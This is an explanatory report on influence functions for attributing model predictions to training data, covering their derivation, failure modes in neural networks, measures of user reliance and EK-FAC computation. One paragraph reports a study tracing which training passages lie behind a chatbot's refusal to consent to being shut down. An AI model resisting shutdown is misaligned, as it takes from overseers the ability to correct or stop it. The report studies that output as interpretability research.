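# Influence functions as explanations of individual predictions, and whether they help people judge a model

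## The question and the basic concepts

An influence function estimates how a machine-learning model's prediction would change if one of its training examples had counted for more or less in training. A developer can rank the training examples by this estimate and show a person the top few as a kind of explanation, on the grounds that the model made its prediction largely because of them. Influence functions are a form of training data attribution, which includes any method that scores training examples by their effect on a model's behaviour.

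In a simple example from *AIDE*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on a public collection of text messages labelled "spam" or "ham". (AIDE is their own method for choosing which influential examples to show.) The classifier correctly marked one message as spam, and they used an influence function to find the four training messages that most supported that prediction. All four were very similar. The researchers object that a user who saw them would learn only that similar texts were labelled "spam", and nothing about what separates spam from other messages.

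Did those four messages drive the verdict, and does seeing them help the user decide whether to accept it? Researchers can investigate the first question without involving users, by removing messages from the training set and retraining the model. An explanation is faithful if it reports what in fact drove the output. The second question requires experiments with people, because showing that an explanation is faithful does not show that it helps anyone. The four near-identical messages may have shaped the verdict and still not help the user decide. A message that had almost no effect on training, meanwhile, might resemble the new one closely enough for the user to notice a mistake.

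### Removing one example

A training example is an input with an answer attached, such as a message and its label. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. They range from a few thousand in a small classifier to billions in a large language model. The loss measures how wrong an output is. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label, so a probability of 0.95 gives a loss of 0.051 and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Training repeatedly computes gradients and adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss, until the average loss over the training examples is low.

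In this report, the query is an input together with the model's output. The ideal way to find out what one training message contributed to that output is to delete the message, retrain the model without it, and give the new model the same input. If the original classifier gives "spam" a probability of 0.95 and the retrained one gives it 0.90, the loss on that verdict rises from 0.051 to 0.105. The difference, 0.054, is the leave-one-out effect of the deleted message. The effect is positive if the message supported the verdict and negative if the verdict would have had a higher probability without it.

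Measuring leave-one-out effects directly requires retraining the model once for every training example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used an email-spam dataset of 4,147 training messages, so a full set of leave-one-out effects would require training 4,147 more models. This is feasible with a simple classifier. But to compare their estimates with real retraining on a small image network, they cut the network to 2,616 parameters and the training data to a tenth, and still checked only the 100 examples with the highest estimated influence. For a language model trained on much of the web, the procedure is infeasible.

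An influence function estimates each training example's leave-one-out effect without retraining the model. It computes this estimate, called an influence score, from the gradients and curvature of the loss in the model already trained.

Even an exact leave-one-out effect can understate the importance of similar training examples. In the spam case, if four near-identical messages all pushed the classifier in the same direction, deleting one leaves three that still push it that way. Each message may then have a small leave-one-out effect even though the four together matter a great deal.

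### Influence, resemblance and shared words

Other methods can find training examples that seem relevant to a query with less computation. A nearest-neighbour search finds the examples that most resemble the query, and a text search can use BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. BM25 does not use the model, so it would return the same list for a good classifier and a broken one. A nearest-neighbour search can use the model's internal representation of each input, which makes the list depend on the model, but it still does not estimate what effect any example had during training.

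Koh and Liang worked out how influence differs from similarity in a simple classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Influence gives more weight to examples that the model fits badly, so outliers can dominate. It also gives more weight to examples that pull the parameters in a direction that the rest of the data barely constrain. They also found training 7s that made the model *less* sure that a new 7 was a 7. A similarity score that compares pixels and labels cannot find such cases, because it treats every training 7 as helpful.

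They then compared two models that sort photographs of dogs from photographs of fish, using a fish that both got right. One was a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, here based on the pixel distance between images. Its training images had less influence the further they were from the test image, and nearby fish mostly helped while nearby dogs mostly hurt, so a nearest-neighbour list would have been a fair substitute. The other was Inception, a neural network for images, with only its top layer retrained. Some of the training images that most helped it to recognise the fish were dogs that looked nothing like the fish in the network's own representation. Such an explanation could easily be faithful without being useful, because a user who asks why the model classified the photograph as a fish, and is shown a dog, may not know what to do with the answer.

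In language models the gap seems to depend on size. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) looked for the training passages behind a chatbot's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages all shared short strings of words with the refusal but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution, and another was about an Israeli coalition with "no right to continue existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passages shared few words with the refusal but had a related theme. The highest-ranked was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. A word search might have found something like the smaller model's list with far less computation, which is why BM25 is the usual baseline.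 The larger model's list is more striking but not necessarily faithful, since Grosse and colleagues warn that influence functions match the effect of real retraining poorly in neural networks.

### What it would mean for the list to help

Overreliance is accepting a model's wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting its right ones. Trust calibration is the degree to which a person's trust or reliance matches whether the model is right. Suppose a spam filter labels about 80 in 100 messages correctly. Because there are only two labels, a user who rejects the filter's label chooses the other one.

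| User | Right verdicts accepted (of 80) | Wrong verdicts accepted (of 20) | All verdicts accepted | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Catches half of the errors, rejects five right verdicts | 75 | 10 | 85 | 85 |
| Rejects 15 verdicts at random (on average) | 68 | 17 | 85 | 71 |

The user who accepts every verdict gets 80 decisions right without checking anything, so a more sceptical user has to beat 80. The discriminating user gains ten correct decisions by catching half of the errors and loses five by rejecting five right verdicts. Rejecting ten right verdicts would have cancelled the gain. The random sceptic accepts as many verdicts as the discriminating user but gets 14 fewer decisions right, so the acceptance rate alone does not show whether an explanation has helped.

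Average trust can rise while calibration gets worse. Suppose the discriminating user rates trust in each verdict from 0 to 100, and gives 90 on average when the filter is right and 50 when it is wrong. The overall average is 82. The filter then starts showing four supporting messages beside every verdict. The user finds them convincing, rates everything at 95 and accepts every verdict. Average trust has risen by 13 points, which a survey of overall trust would count as an improvement, but the 40-point gap between right and wrong verdicts has vanished and correct decisions have fallen from 85 to 80.

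These numbers are invented, but the problem they illustrate is a real concern for this kind of explanation. Every verdict, right or wrong, has a top four, because the ranking puts first the examples that most supported the model's output. Users who treat the mere presence of supporting examples as evidence are therefore pushed equally towards accepting right and wrong verdicts. The list can help only if its content differs between right and wrong verdicts in a way that people can see. For example, a supporting message might have an obviously wrong label or be unrelated to the query.

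Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output. It is a reasonable test of whether someone understands the model, but a poor substitute for calibration. A user who knows that the filter flags every message containing a telephone number could predict all 100 outputs and still not know which 20 are wrong. To find the errors, the user also needs some independent knowledge of what counts as spam.

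### Trust ratings and measured reliance

Trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is behaviour, which they measure by recording what people do with a system's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice and argues that ratings of trust or confidence do not show whether people rely on the right answers. People may rate a system highly merely because it tends to agree with them, or they may distrust a system but have to use it anyway.

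Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* that agreeing with a model doesn't show reliance on it if the person already held the same view. So 20 of the 22 experiments in the review ask for a decision first, then show the advice, then allow a revision. This procedure yields two measures, both from earlier work by Max Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of those where the person was initially wrong and the model was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps the right answer, out of those where the person was initially right and the model was wrong. Ideally, both equal 1.

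Suppose the discriminating user from the table goes through this procedure. On the filter's 20 errors, the user starts with the right label 12 times, then keeps it on ten of them and switches to the filter's wrong label on two. On the other eight, the user independently makes the same mistake as the filter. On the filter's 80 correct verdicts, the user agrees from the start on 65 and disagrees on 15, then switches to the filter's label on ten of those and keeps the wrong label on five. Relative self-reliance is 10 out of 12, or 0.83, and relative AI reliance is 10 out of 15, or 0.67. The user accepted 85 of the filter's verdicts and would have reached 73 of them alone.

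How much does this person overrely? It depends on the denominator:

- The user went along with 10 of the filter's 20 errors, which makes 50%. Raees and Papangelis call this way of counting the traditional view, and ten of their 22 studies take it.
- If only the cases where the user began with the right answer count, the figure is 2 out of 12, or 17%. This follows Schemmer's scheme, the "appropriateness" view, which another ten studies adopt.
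- The formula for overreliance in the review's own appendix divides the same two cases by all 27 initial disagreements, and gives 7%.

The remaining two studies take a "dominance" view, which also includes the cases of initial agreement and labels each outcome as beneficial or detrimental. The user and the 100 messages are the same throughout, so a report that an explanation halved overreliance means little unless readers know what the researchers divided by. Comparing percentages between studies is even riskier. Raees and Papangelis find no consensus on the measures. The most common is the accuracy of the final decision, used in 16 studies, followed by overreliance in 13, while only eight measure underreliance. Nearly all of the participants were novices, mostly crowd workers, and the task often had nothing to do with their expertise.

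The review also lists example-based explanations among the interventions that had no effect on appropriate reliance, citing three studies. This is discouraging, but it is limited evidence about influence functions because the category does not separate examples chosen for their influence from those chosen for their resemblance to the query.

### Where the method came from

Influence functions are older than the models they are now used to explain. Hampel (1974) introduced the idea in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* to study how well statistical methods hold up when some of the data are wrong, a property called robustness. He treated the influence curve as essentially the first derivative of an estimator (a rule that turns a sample into a number, such as the mean). It describes how far the estimate moves when a little weight is added to an observation at a given value.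 As the observation gets more extreme, this effect grows without limit for the mean but stays bounded for the median, so one absurd entry in a table of incomes can badly distort the mean while barely changing the median.

During the 1970s and 1980s, R. Dennis Cook and other statisticians turned related ideas into diagnostics for regression, to find the data points that most affected a fitted line. The datasets were tiny by present standards; Koh and Liang mention one from 1980 with 24 observations. Their paper applied the method to modern machine learning. It measured influence on the loss for a single query instead of on the statistician's estimate, and used approximations that made the calculation feasible for neural networks.

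"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" lists providing explanations to the people a model's decisions affect as one reason for wanting to understand its predictions, but its experiments showed users no examples. The email-spam study flipped the labels of a random tenth of the training messages and ranked the messages by influence, so that an inspector could check the most suspicious ones first. This uncovered the flipped labels faster than checking at random or starting with the messages of highest loss, but the inspector was simulated and corrected every flipped label it checked.

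## The mathematics of an influence score

The formula Koh and Liang used to rank the mislabelled emails can be derived in a few lines of calculus. The derivation holds for simple models but fails in several ways for neural networks.

### From a weight to a score

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, L(z, θ) for the loss on a training example z, and J(θ) for the average loss over all n training examples. Training looks for the θ that makes J as small as possible. An example is either in the training set or out of it, and a yes-or-no choice has no derivative, so the derivation gives z an adjustable extra weight ε and minimises

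J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At ε = 0 this is ordinary training. At ε = −1/n the extra term cancels z's share of the average, which amounts to removing z. (The remaining losses are still divided by n instead of n − 1, but that does not move the minimum.)

Write θ(ε) for the parameters that minimise this sum. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

This is true for every small ε, so the derivative of the left side with respect to ε must also be zero. At ε = 0 that gives

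H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how the training loss curves around the trained parameters. The implicit function theorem guarantees that θ(ε) exists and changes smoothly near ε = 0 as long as H has an inverse. Extra weight on z pushes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on z. The inverse Hessian makes this push larger in directions where the training loss is nearly flat, and smaller in directions where it curves steeply, because moving that way would raise the loss on the other examples more.

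Removing z means setting ε to −1/n, so the parameters should shift by about H⁻¹∇L(z)/n. By the chain rule, the query's loss should then change by that shift multiplied by the query's own gradient. This gives the influence score of example z on query q:

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The raised T turns the column of numbers in ∇L(q) into a row, so the product is a single number. Removing z should raise the query's loss by I/n, so a positive score, like a positive leave-one-out effect, means z supports the output.

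The sign of an influence score differs between papers. Koh and Liang report the effect of adding weight to an example, which gives the opposite sign to the one used here, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in a footnote to *Under the Influence*. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) use the same sign as this report in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*. Anyone comparing "most helpful" lists from two implementations should first check which sign convention each one uses.

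### The mean of four numbers

Suppose a model always predicts its one parameter, θ, and is trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. The loss on a number x is ½(x − θ)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so training gives θ = 4. The second derivative of the loss is 1 everywhere, so H = 1. For the query 5, the model's loss is ½(5 − 4)² = 0.5.

The gradient of the loss on x is θ − x, which is −1 for the query and −6 for the training example 10. The influence score of 10 is therefore (−1) × 1 × (−6) = 6, and removing 10 should raise the query's loss by 6/4 = 1.5. Refitting without 10 gives θ = 2 and a query loss of 4.5, a rise of 4.0.

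| Removed | Gradient at θ = 4 | Influence score | Predicted change in query loss | θ after refitting | True change in query loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6 | 6 | +1.5 | 2 | +4.0 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −0.25 | 4.33 | −0.28 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | −0.5 | 4.67 | −0.44 |
| 1 | 3 | −3 | −0.75 | 5 | −0.5 |

The predictions have the right ranking and signs but the wrong sizes. The error for 10 has two causes. First, the formula uses the curvature of all four losses, although removing 10 also removes its share of the curvature, so it predicts a shift in θ of 1.5 when the true shift is 2. Second, it treats the query's loss as a straight line, but the loss is a parabola that gets steeper as θ moves away from 5. Correcting the shift raises the predicted change in the query's loss from 1.5 to 2.0, and using the parabola adds the other 2.0. For the small numbers, the two errors have opposite signs and partly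 cancel.

Both errors shrink as the dataset grows. If each of the four numbers occurs a thousand times, the predicted effect of removing a single 10 is 0.0015 and the true effect is 0.0015015. So for a simple model with plenty of data, the influence score very nearly equals the leave-one-out effect.

### The assumptions that neural networks break

The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, that the Hessian is invertible, and that the change to the training data is small enough for a linear approximation. Estimating the mean of a large sample meets all four conditions, but neural networks don't reliably meet any of them.

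A network with more parameters than training examples usually has many settings that fit the data equally well, and which one training finds depends partly on the random starting point. Retraining without z can therefore end far from the original model for reasons unrelated to z. Even so, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, prove that if the gradient is zero at the trained parameters and the Hessian there has an inverse, the reweighted loss also has a point of zero gradient nearby, and the formula gives the direction towards it. Actual retraining is not guaranteed to reach that point.

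Developers also stop training early, to save computation or to keep the model from fitting its training data too closely. The gradient of J is then not zero, so the first equation of the derivation is false. Retraining from the current parameters mixes the effect of removing z with the effect of training longer.

The Hessian also causes numerical trouble. Suppose the model of the mean had two parameters, a and b, and predicted a + b. Every pair that sums to 4 fits equally well, so the loss is flat along that line and H has no inverse. Networks have many nearly flat directions, in which the inverse magnifies small errors, and some directions in which the loss curves downwards. The usual remedy, damping, adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.01, a direction of curvature 1 counts almost as much as before, but a direction of curvature 0.01 counts half as much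 as before, so damping can change the ranking of the examples as well as stabilise it. Damping may also be too weak to offset downward curvature. In one image network, Schioppa and colleagues found a curvature of about −5, while the regularisation was of the order of 0.0001. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) instead replaces the inverse with a covariance estimated over the loss landscape around the trained parameters.

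Training can amplify the small change made by removing one example in a million, because slightly different parameters give a slightly different gradient at the next step, and so on. Schioppa and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far apart two training runs can drift when their losses differ slightly, and the limit grows exponentially with the sum of the step sizes. Upper limits are often pessimistic, but when they gave 16 training examples extra weight in a language model and an image network, the parameters did diverge exponentially, even though both runs used the data in the same order. They regard the assumption that the parameters stay close as the only one that cannot be repaired, and conclude that influence scores can predict only the effect of a limited number of further training steps.

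In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) give a more favorable justification for the formula, based on unrolled differentiation. This method takes the derivative through every step of a particular training run, so it needs more computation but does not require a single minimum. Under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate its result once training has gone on long enough, which helps to explain why the scores are informative about networks at all. Schioppa's objection still applies, because unrolled differentiation is also a straight-line estimate, and a score can match it closely and still be wrong about a change that training has amplified.

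### Five differences from leave-one-out

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) tested how much each broken assumption matters. They set up a series of training procedures that leads from true leave-one-out retraining to the influence score, changing one thing at each step, and measured how far the model's outputs moved between steps, averaged over the training data. The table gives their results for a small network that classifies images of clothing and for a two-layer language model.

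| Difference | What changes at this link | Clothing images | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining begins from the trained parameters, not from the original random start | 2.97 | 57.9 |
| Proximity gap | A penalty, the counterpart of damping, keeps the parameters near their present values | 0.39 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence gap | The model's present outputs replace the true labels as the target | 0.41 | 61.7 |
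| Linearization error | A straight-line estimate replaces the training | 0.00 | 5.0 |
| Solver error | An approximate calculation replaces the exact inverse of the curvature matrix | 0.01 | 3.3 |

The two models' outputs are on different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. For a logistic regression, a simple classifier that satisfies the assumptions, all five differences were zero to three decimal places.

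Bae and colleagues call only the linearization and solver terms "errors". They call the other three "gaps" because each is the difference between the correct solutions of two different problems, which more accurate computation would not reduce. In nearly every model the gaps were far larger than the errors, which suggests that the influence score is a fairly accurate estimate of something other than the leave-one-out effect. The language model supports this interpretation least, because its linearization error was about a sixth of its smallest gap, which is not negligible.

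The mix also depends on choices unrelated to the example under study. For networks trained on handwritten digits, longer training reduced the non-convergence gap and greater width reduced the linearization error. Stronger damping reduced both errors but widened the proximity gap, so it gives a more precise estimate of a quantity further from leave-one-out.

### The proximal Bregman response function

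Bae and colleagues call the quantity that the score does estimate the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let θˢ be the parameters at which training stopped, and f(θ, xᵢ) the model's output on the i-th training input. The PBRF is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

Setting ε to −1/n again stands for removing z. (Bae and colleagues subtract the middle term, so their ε has the opposite sign.) The last term is a penalty for moving the parameters away from θˢ. D is a Bregman divergence, a measure of how far a new output y lies from the present output yˢ. With the loss written as a function of the output and the label t, it is

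D(y, yˢ) = L(y, t) − L(yˢ, t) − ∇L(yˢ, t)ᵀ(y − yˢ)

For the squared loss in the earlier example, this reduces to ½(y − yˢ)², which does not depend on the label. It therefore penalises any change from the model's current outputs, whether or not those outputs were correct.

The whole expression describes a thought experiment in which we make the finished model worse on z while keeping its parameters, and its outputs on the training inputs, close to their current values. The new parameters show how the model would respond.

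This construction gets round three of the broken assumptions. At ε = 0 both penalties are zero at θˢ and cannot be negative anywhere, so θˢ is a minimum even if training stopped early. The curvature there is G + λI, where I is the identity matrix and G is the Gauss–Newton matrix. G combines the curvature of the loss, as a function of the outputs, with the first derivatives of the outputs, and leaves out the curvature of the network itself. For the usual losses it has no downward-curving directions, so adding any positive damping guarantees an inverse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, then applies the implicit function theorem just as before. The result is the score that developers already compute for networks:

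I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z)

*Steering by Influence* (2026) accordingly treats the damped score as the exact influence on a different object, rather than an approximation of the influence on the original one. The score is exact only as the slope at ε = 0. Estimating the effect of removing a whole example still requires linear extrapolation from that slope, and for large networks the matrix itself must be approximated.

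The mean of four numbers shows the effect of the substitution. If training has reached θ = 4 and there is no damping, the PBRF for removing 10 is θ = 2, the same as refitting gives. If training instead stopped early, at θ = 3.5, the loss on the query 5 is 1.125. Removing 3 and training to the end takes θ to 4.33 and cuts that loss by 0.90, but finishing training with nothing removed would have cut it by 0.63. The PBRF moves θ only from 3.5 to 3.67 and cuts the loss by 0.24, and the influence score predicts a cut of 0.19. A developer who wanted to know what the number 3 contributed would probably find 0.24 and 0.19 more informative than 0.90.

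On five networks trained on handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues found that the changes in loss predicted by influence functions had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with those the PBRF gave, compared with −0.55 to 0.45 for retraining from scratch. However, a list of influential examples depends on how the scores rank, and the rank correlation with the PBRF was as low as 0.52 in one network. The researchers also deleted only 20 randomly chosen examples per model, which would rarely include any of the few at the top of a user's list. The test is therefore better evidence about scores in general than about the scores people see.

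### Whether the substitute explains a prediction

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes from this work that researchers should separate the target of an attribution from the approximation they use to estimate it. Bae and colleagues show that the approximation is decent, but that leaves open whether the target is worth estimating, particularly for someone who wants to know why the model gave a certain answer.

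They first argue that ordinary retraining is a weak alternative, because with an unfinished model it largely measures the effect of more training, which they call a nuisance. To check this, they continued training the same model twice, once with the example and once without, and took the difference. Agreement with influence functions rose sharply, with the correlation on the clothing images going from 0.05 to 0.69. Part of the apparent failure of influence functions therefore came from how it was measured. They add that most uses of influence functions do not require exact leave-one-out effects. When they gave random labels to a tenth of a set of handwritten digits, a PBRF-based ranking found over 80% of the mislabelled images within the first 20% inspected, and influence functions did about as well.

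The label experiment provides little evidence about explanations, though. It used no query and ranked each image by its influence on its *own* loss, which is a good way to find images that are hard for the model to fit. A method could do this very well and still choose the wrong examples to explain a prediction.

The PBRF starts from a model that has already learned from z, and works out what happens if that model becomes slightly worse on z. A commenter on the forum post *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out* objects that learning an example and later unlearning it is not equivalent to never having learned it. Suppose a few worked solutions early in training taught a model a method for long division, and thousands of later examples reinforced it. Without the early solutions, the model might have learned something else. But the finished model has the method, and its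 outputs on the later examples help to keep the method in place, so the early solutions may get scores near zero. Grosse and colleagues concede the general point. They expect influence functions to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits (groups of internal components that together carry out a task) or a large-scale reorganization of the model's internal representations. They tested how well their scores match the PBRF, but left open how well the PBRF captures what they wanted to understand.

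The objection seems right about the word "because". The PBRF cannot show that a model said something because it was trained on certain passages, since that is a claim about how the model came to be. A high score can support the narrower claim that the current model's output is especially sensitive to a small change in how it treats a passage. Schioppa and colleagues reject the leave-one-out reading for different reasons, but they also end up with a local quantity, the effect of a short stretch of further training. As the forum post suggests, high scores can still be a source of hypotheses about which changes to a dataset would change a model's behaviour, to be tested by making the changes.

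A list of influential training passages can accurately report the finished model's sensitivities and still give an unfaithful account of where its behaviour came from. A user who sees four passages under the heading "why the model said this" can't tell whether they show what the model is sensitive to or where the behaviour came from.

### Random seeds

For a neural network, the leave-one-out effect varies between training runs instead of being a single number. Developers choose the starting parameters and the order of the data at random, usually with a number called a seed that fixes the choices, and two runs on identical data with different seeds give different models. If a developer removes an example and retrains with a new seed, the change in the query's loss comes partly from the random choices in both runs.

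Suppose that removing a message raises the query's loss by 0.01 on average, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the variation follows a bell curve, comparing one run with the message and one without would give the wrong sign about 44% of the time. Estimating the average effect of that one message with a standard error of 0.005 would take about 200 pairs of runs.

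Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that researchers should describe this variation instead of treating it as noise. On their account, a dataset determines a distribution of possible models, and removing an example changes that distribution. The "most influential" example could then be the one that shifts the average output most, the one that increases the variance most, or the one that moves the whole distribution furthest, as measured by the Wasserstein distance (roughly, how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other).

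These criteria can rank different examples first. In a small simulated regression, one data point had the largest effect on the average output. The neighbouring point had only a modest effect on the average, but removing it made the retrained models' outputs differ sharply, and it ranked first on the Wasserstein measure. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found images of handwritten digits with the same property and confirmed it by retraining. A ranking by average effect would miss such examples, although they may keep the model's answer stable.

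The distribution covers all the models that the same data might have produced, but a user who wants a prediction explained is looking at the output of one of them. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that data attribution methods usually predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, not how this particular model would have behaved with different data. They propose fixing every random choice in training so that only the data can change the outcome. The leave-one-out effect is then a single number again, and it describes the model that gave the answer. That makes it the better target for an explanation, but the ranking of examples may partly reflect the accidents of one run, since the example that mattered most under one seed may not matter under another.

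### What examples do together

The formula scores a group of examples by adding its members' influence scores for the loss on a query. Real effects do not add up this way, as the mean of four numbers shows. According to the formula, removing 1 should lower the loss on the query 5 by 0.75, and removing 2 should lower it by 0.5, so removing both should lower it by 1.25. Removing either number alone does move θ closer to the query, but removing both moves it past the query to 6.5, and the loss rises by 0.625. Adding the true effects of the single removals, −0.5 and −0.44, would also wrongly predict a drop in the loss.

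Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) also describe the opposite danger in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. Every member of a cluster can get a low score even though the cluster as a whole matters a great deal, as with the four near-identical spam messages.

Part of the problem is that the influence formula uses the curvature (the Hessian) of the full dataset, however many examples are removed. Koh and colleagues compare it with a Newton step, which recomputes the Hessian without the removed group and gives the exact parameter shift when the loss is quadratic. In the example, the influence formula predicts a shift of 1.25 when 1 and 2 are removed. The Newton step doubles this to the correct 2.5, because removing them halves the curvature. The correction takes a lot of computation, since each group needs its own inverse Hessian.

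In practice the simple sum did better than this suggests. Koh and colleagues found that, on logistic regressions, it ranked groups of up to a quarter of the training data in nearly the right order, although it often badly underestimated the size of their effects. They could not fully explain why. They proved that the sum and the true effect must be related in some special cases, such as the effect of a group on its own loss, but they also constructed datasets in which the sum has the wrong sign or ranks groups in the wrong order. These results are for models with a single minimum, so they may not hold for neural networks. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) add a second-order term to the straight-line estimate and report better agreement with the true effects of groups, again for linear models.

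Influence scores rate each training example separately, so the four highest-scoring examples may not be the four whose removal together would change the prediction most. Finding that set means searching over combinations, and even 1,000 training examples can form more than 41 billion sets of four.

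## How the scores are computed for large models

The damped influence score, ∇L(q)ᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z), is hard to compute for two reasons. The curvature matrix G has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with a billion parameters it has 10¹⁸ entries and is far too large to store or invert. The score also requires the gradient ∇L(z) for every training example that might appear on the list. Grosse and colleagues point out that computing these gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining the model, which already cost millions of dollars in 2023.

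Multiplying the inverse by the query's gradient first gives a single vector, v = (G + λI)⁻¹∇L(q), and each training example's score is the dot product of v with that example's gradient. A developer therefore has to solve the inversion problem only once per query, not once per training example.

### Iterative solvers

Koh and Liang computed v with iterative methods, which never write out G. These methods need only the product of G with a vector, and each such product costs at least as much as a gradient. Conjugate gradient, a standard method for large systems of linear equations, has to go through the whole training set at every step. LiSSA, which Koh and Liang found more practical, uses a small random batch instead. It starts from r₀ = ∇L(q) and repeats

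r_j = ∇L(q) + (I − α(G̃ + λI)) r_{j−1}

where G̃ is the batch's estimate of the curvature and α is a constant small enough to make the process converge. After enough steps, αr_j is close to v.

LiSSA needs more steps when the loss is flatter. Suppose the query's gradient is 1 along a single direction, and α = 1. If the damped curvature is 0.5, the answer is 1/0.5 = 2. LiSSA produces 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and is within 0.1% of the answer after ten steps. If the damped curvature is 0.001, the answer is 1,000, but LiSSA has reached only 11 after ten steps. In practice it often takes thousands of steps, and it has to start again for every query.

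Stopping the series early underestimates the contribution of flat directions most, which resembles adding more damping. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) makes this point about ASTRA, a recent method that cuts off such a series and reportedly predicts the effects of retraining better than EK-FAC.

### K-FAC

James Martens and Roger Grosse devised K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) in 2015 to speed up training. It replaces G with a matrix that is easy to invert.

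Most of a network's parameters are in linear layers. A linear layer takes a vector a of M numbers and multiplies it by a weight matrix W with P rows and M columns, giving the output s = Wa. (Many layers also add a constant, which changes nothing important here.) If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to s, the gradient with respect to the weights is an outer product:

∇_W L = g aᵀ

The entry in row i and column j is g_i × a_j, so M + P numbers determine all MP entries.

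The layer's part of G consists of averages of products of these entries, taken over the data. For the weight in row i and column j and the weight in row k and column l, the average is E[g_i g_k a_j a_l]. K-FAC assumes that a layer's inputs vary independently of the gradients at its output, so that the average splits in two:

E[g_i g_k a_j a_l] ≈ E[g_i g_k] × E[a_j a_l]

Two small matrices then contain everything the method needs: A = E[aaᵀ], of size M × M, and S = E[ggᵀ], of size P × P. The approximate curvature is their Kronecker product A ⊗ S, which consists of every entry of A multiplied by every entry of S. Nobody has to write it out, because applying its inverse to a query gradient V, arranged as a P × M matrix like W, gives

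S⁻¹ V A⁻¹

When collecting g, K-FAC samples the labels from the model's own predictions instead of using the true ones. For a language model, this makes the average of the gradient products equal G. With the true labels, the average would be the empirical Fisher matrix, which approximates the curvature less accurately.

The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has a single weight, and in half of the cases the input a is 1 and the gradient g is 3, while in the other half a is 3 and g is 1. The true curvature is the average of a²g², which is 9. K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of g², both of which are 5, and gets 25. If large inputs had coincided with large gradients (3 with 3, and 1 with 1), the true curvature would have been 41 and K-FAC would still have given 25.

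### EK-FAC step by step

EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version that Thomas George and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps the directions K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each of them. The full procedure for a layer is:

1. Run the model on a sample of the training data, draw labels from its predictions, and average aaᵀ and ggᵀ to get A and S.
2. Decompose both matrices into eigenvectors and eigenvalues: A = Q_A Λ_A Q_Aᵀ and S = Q_S Λ_S Q_Sᵀ. The columns of Q_A and Q_S are the eigenvectors.
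3. Run the model on the data again. Rotate each gradient D into the new directions and average the squares: Λ_ij = E[(Q_Sᵀ D Q_A)²_ij]. These are the corrected eigenvalues. (K-FAC would have used the i-th eigenvalue of S times the j-th eigenvalue of A.)
4. For each query, take the gradient V and compute v = Q_S [(Q_Sᵀ V Q_A) ⊘ (Λ + λ)] Q_Aᵀ, where ⊘ means division entry by entry and λ is added to every entry of Λ.
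5. For each training example, multiply v entry by entry with that example's gradient and add up the results. The sum over all layers is the influence score.

A developer carries out the first three steps once per model and the fourth once per query. In the single-weight example, step 3 averages a²g² directly and gets the correct value of 9. In a larger layer, step 3 corrects only part of the error, because EK-FAC gets the curvature right along each of its directions but leaves out how the gradients along different directions vary together.

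Grosse and colleagues set the damping λ in each layer to a tenth of the layer's average corrected eigenvalue. This damping reduces the weight of a direction with average curvature by about 9%, and the weight of a direction with a hundredth of that curvature by about 91%.

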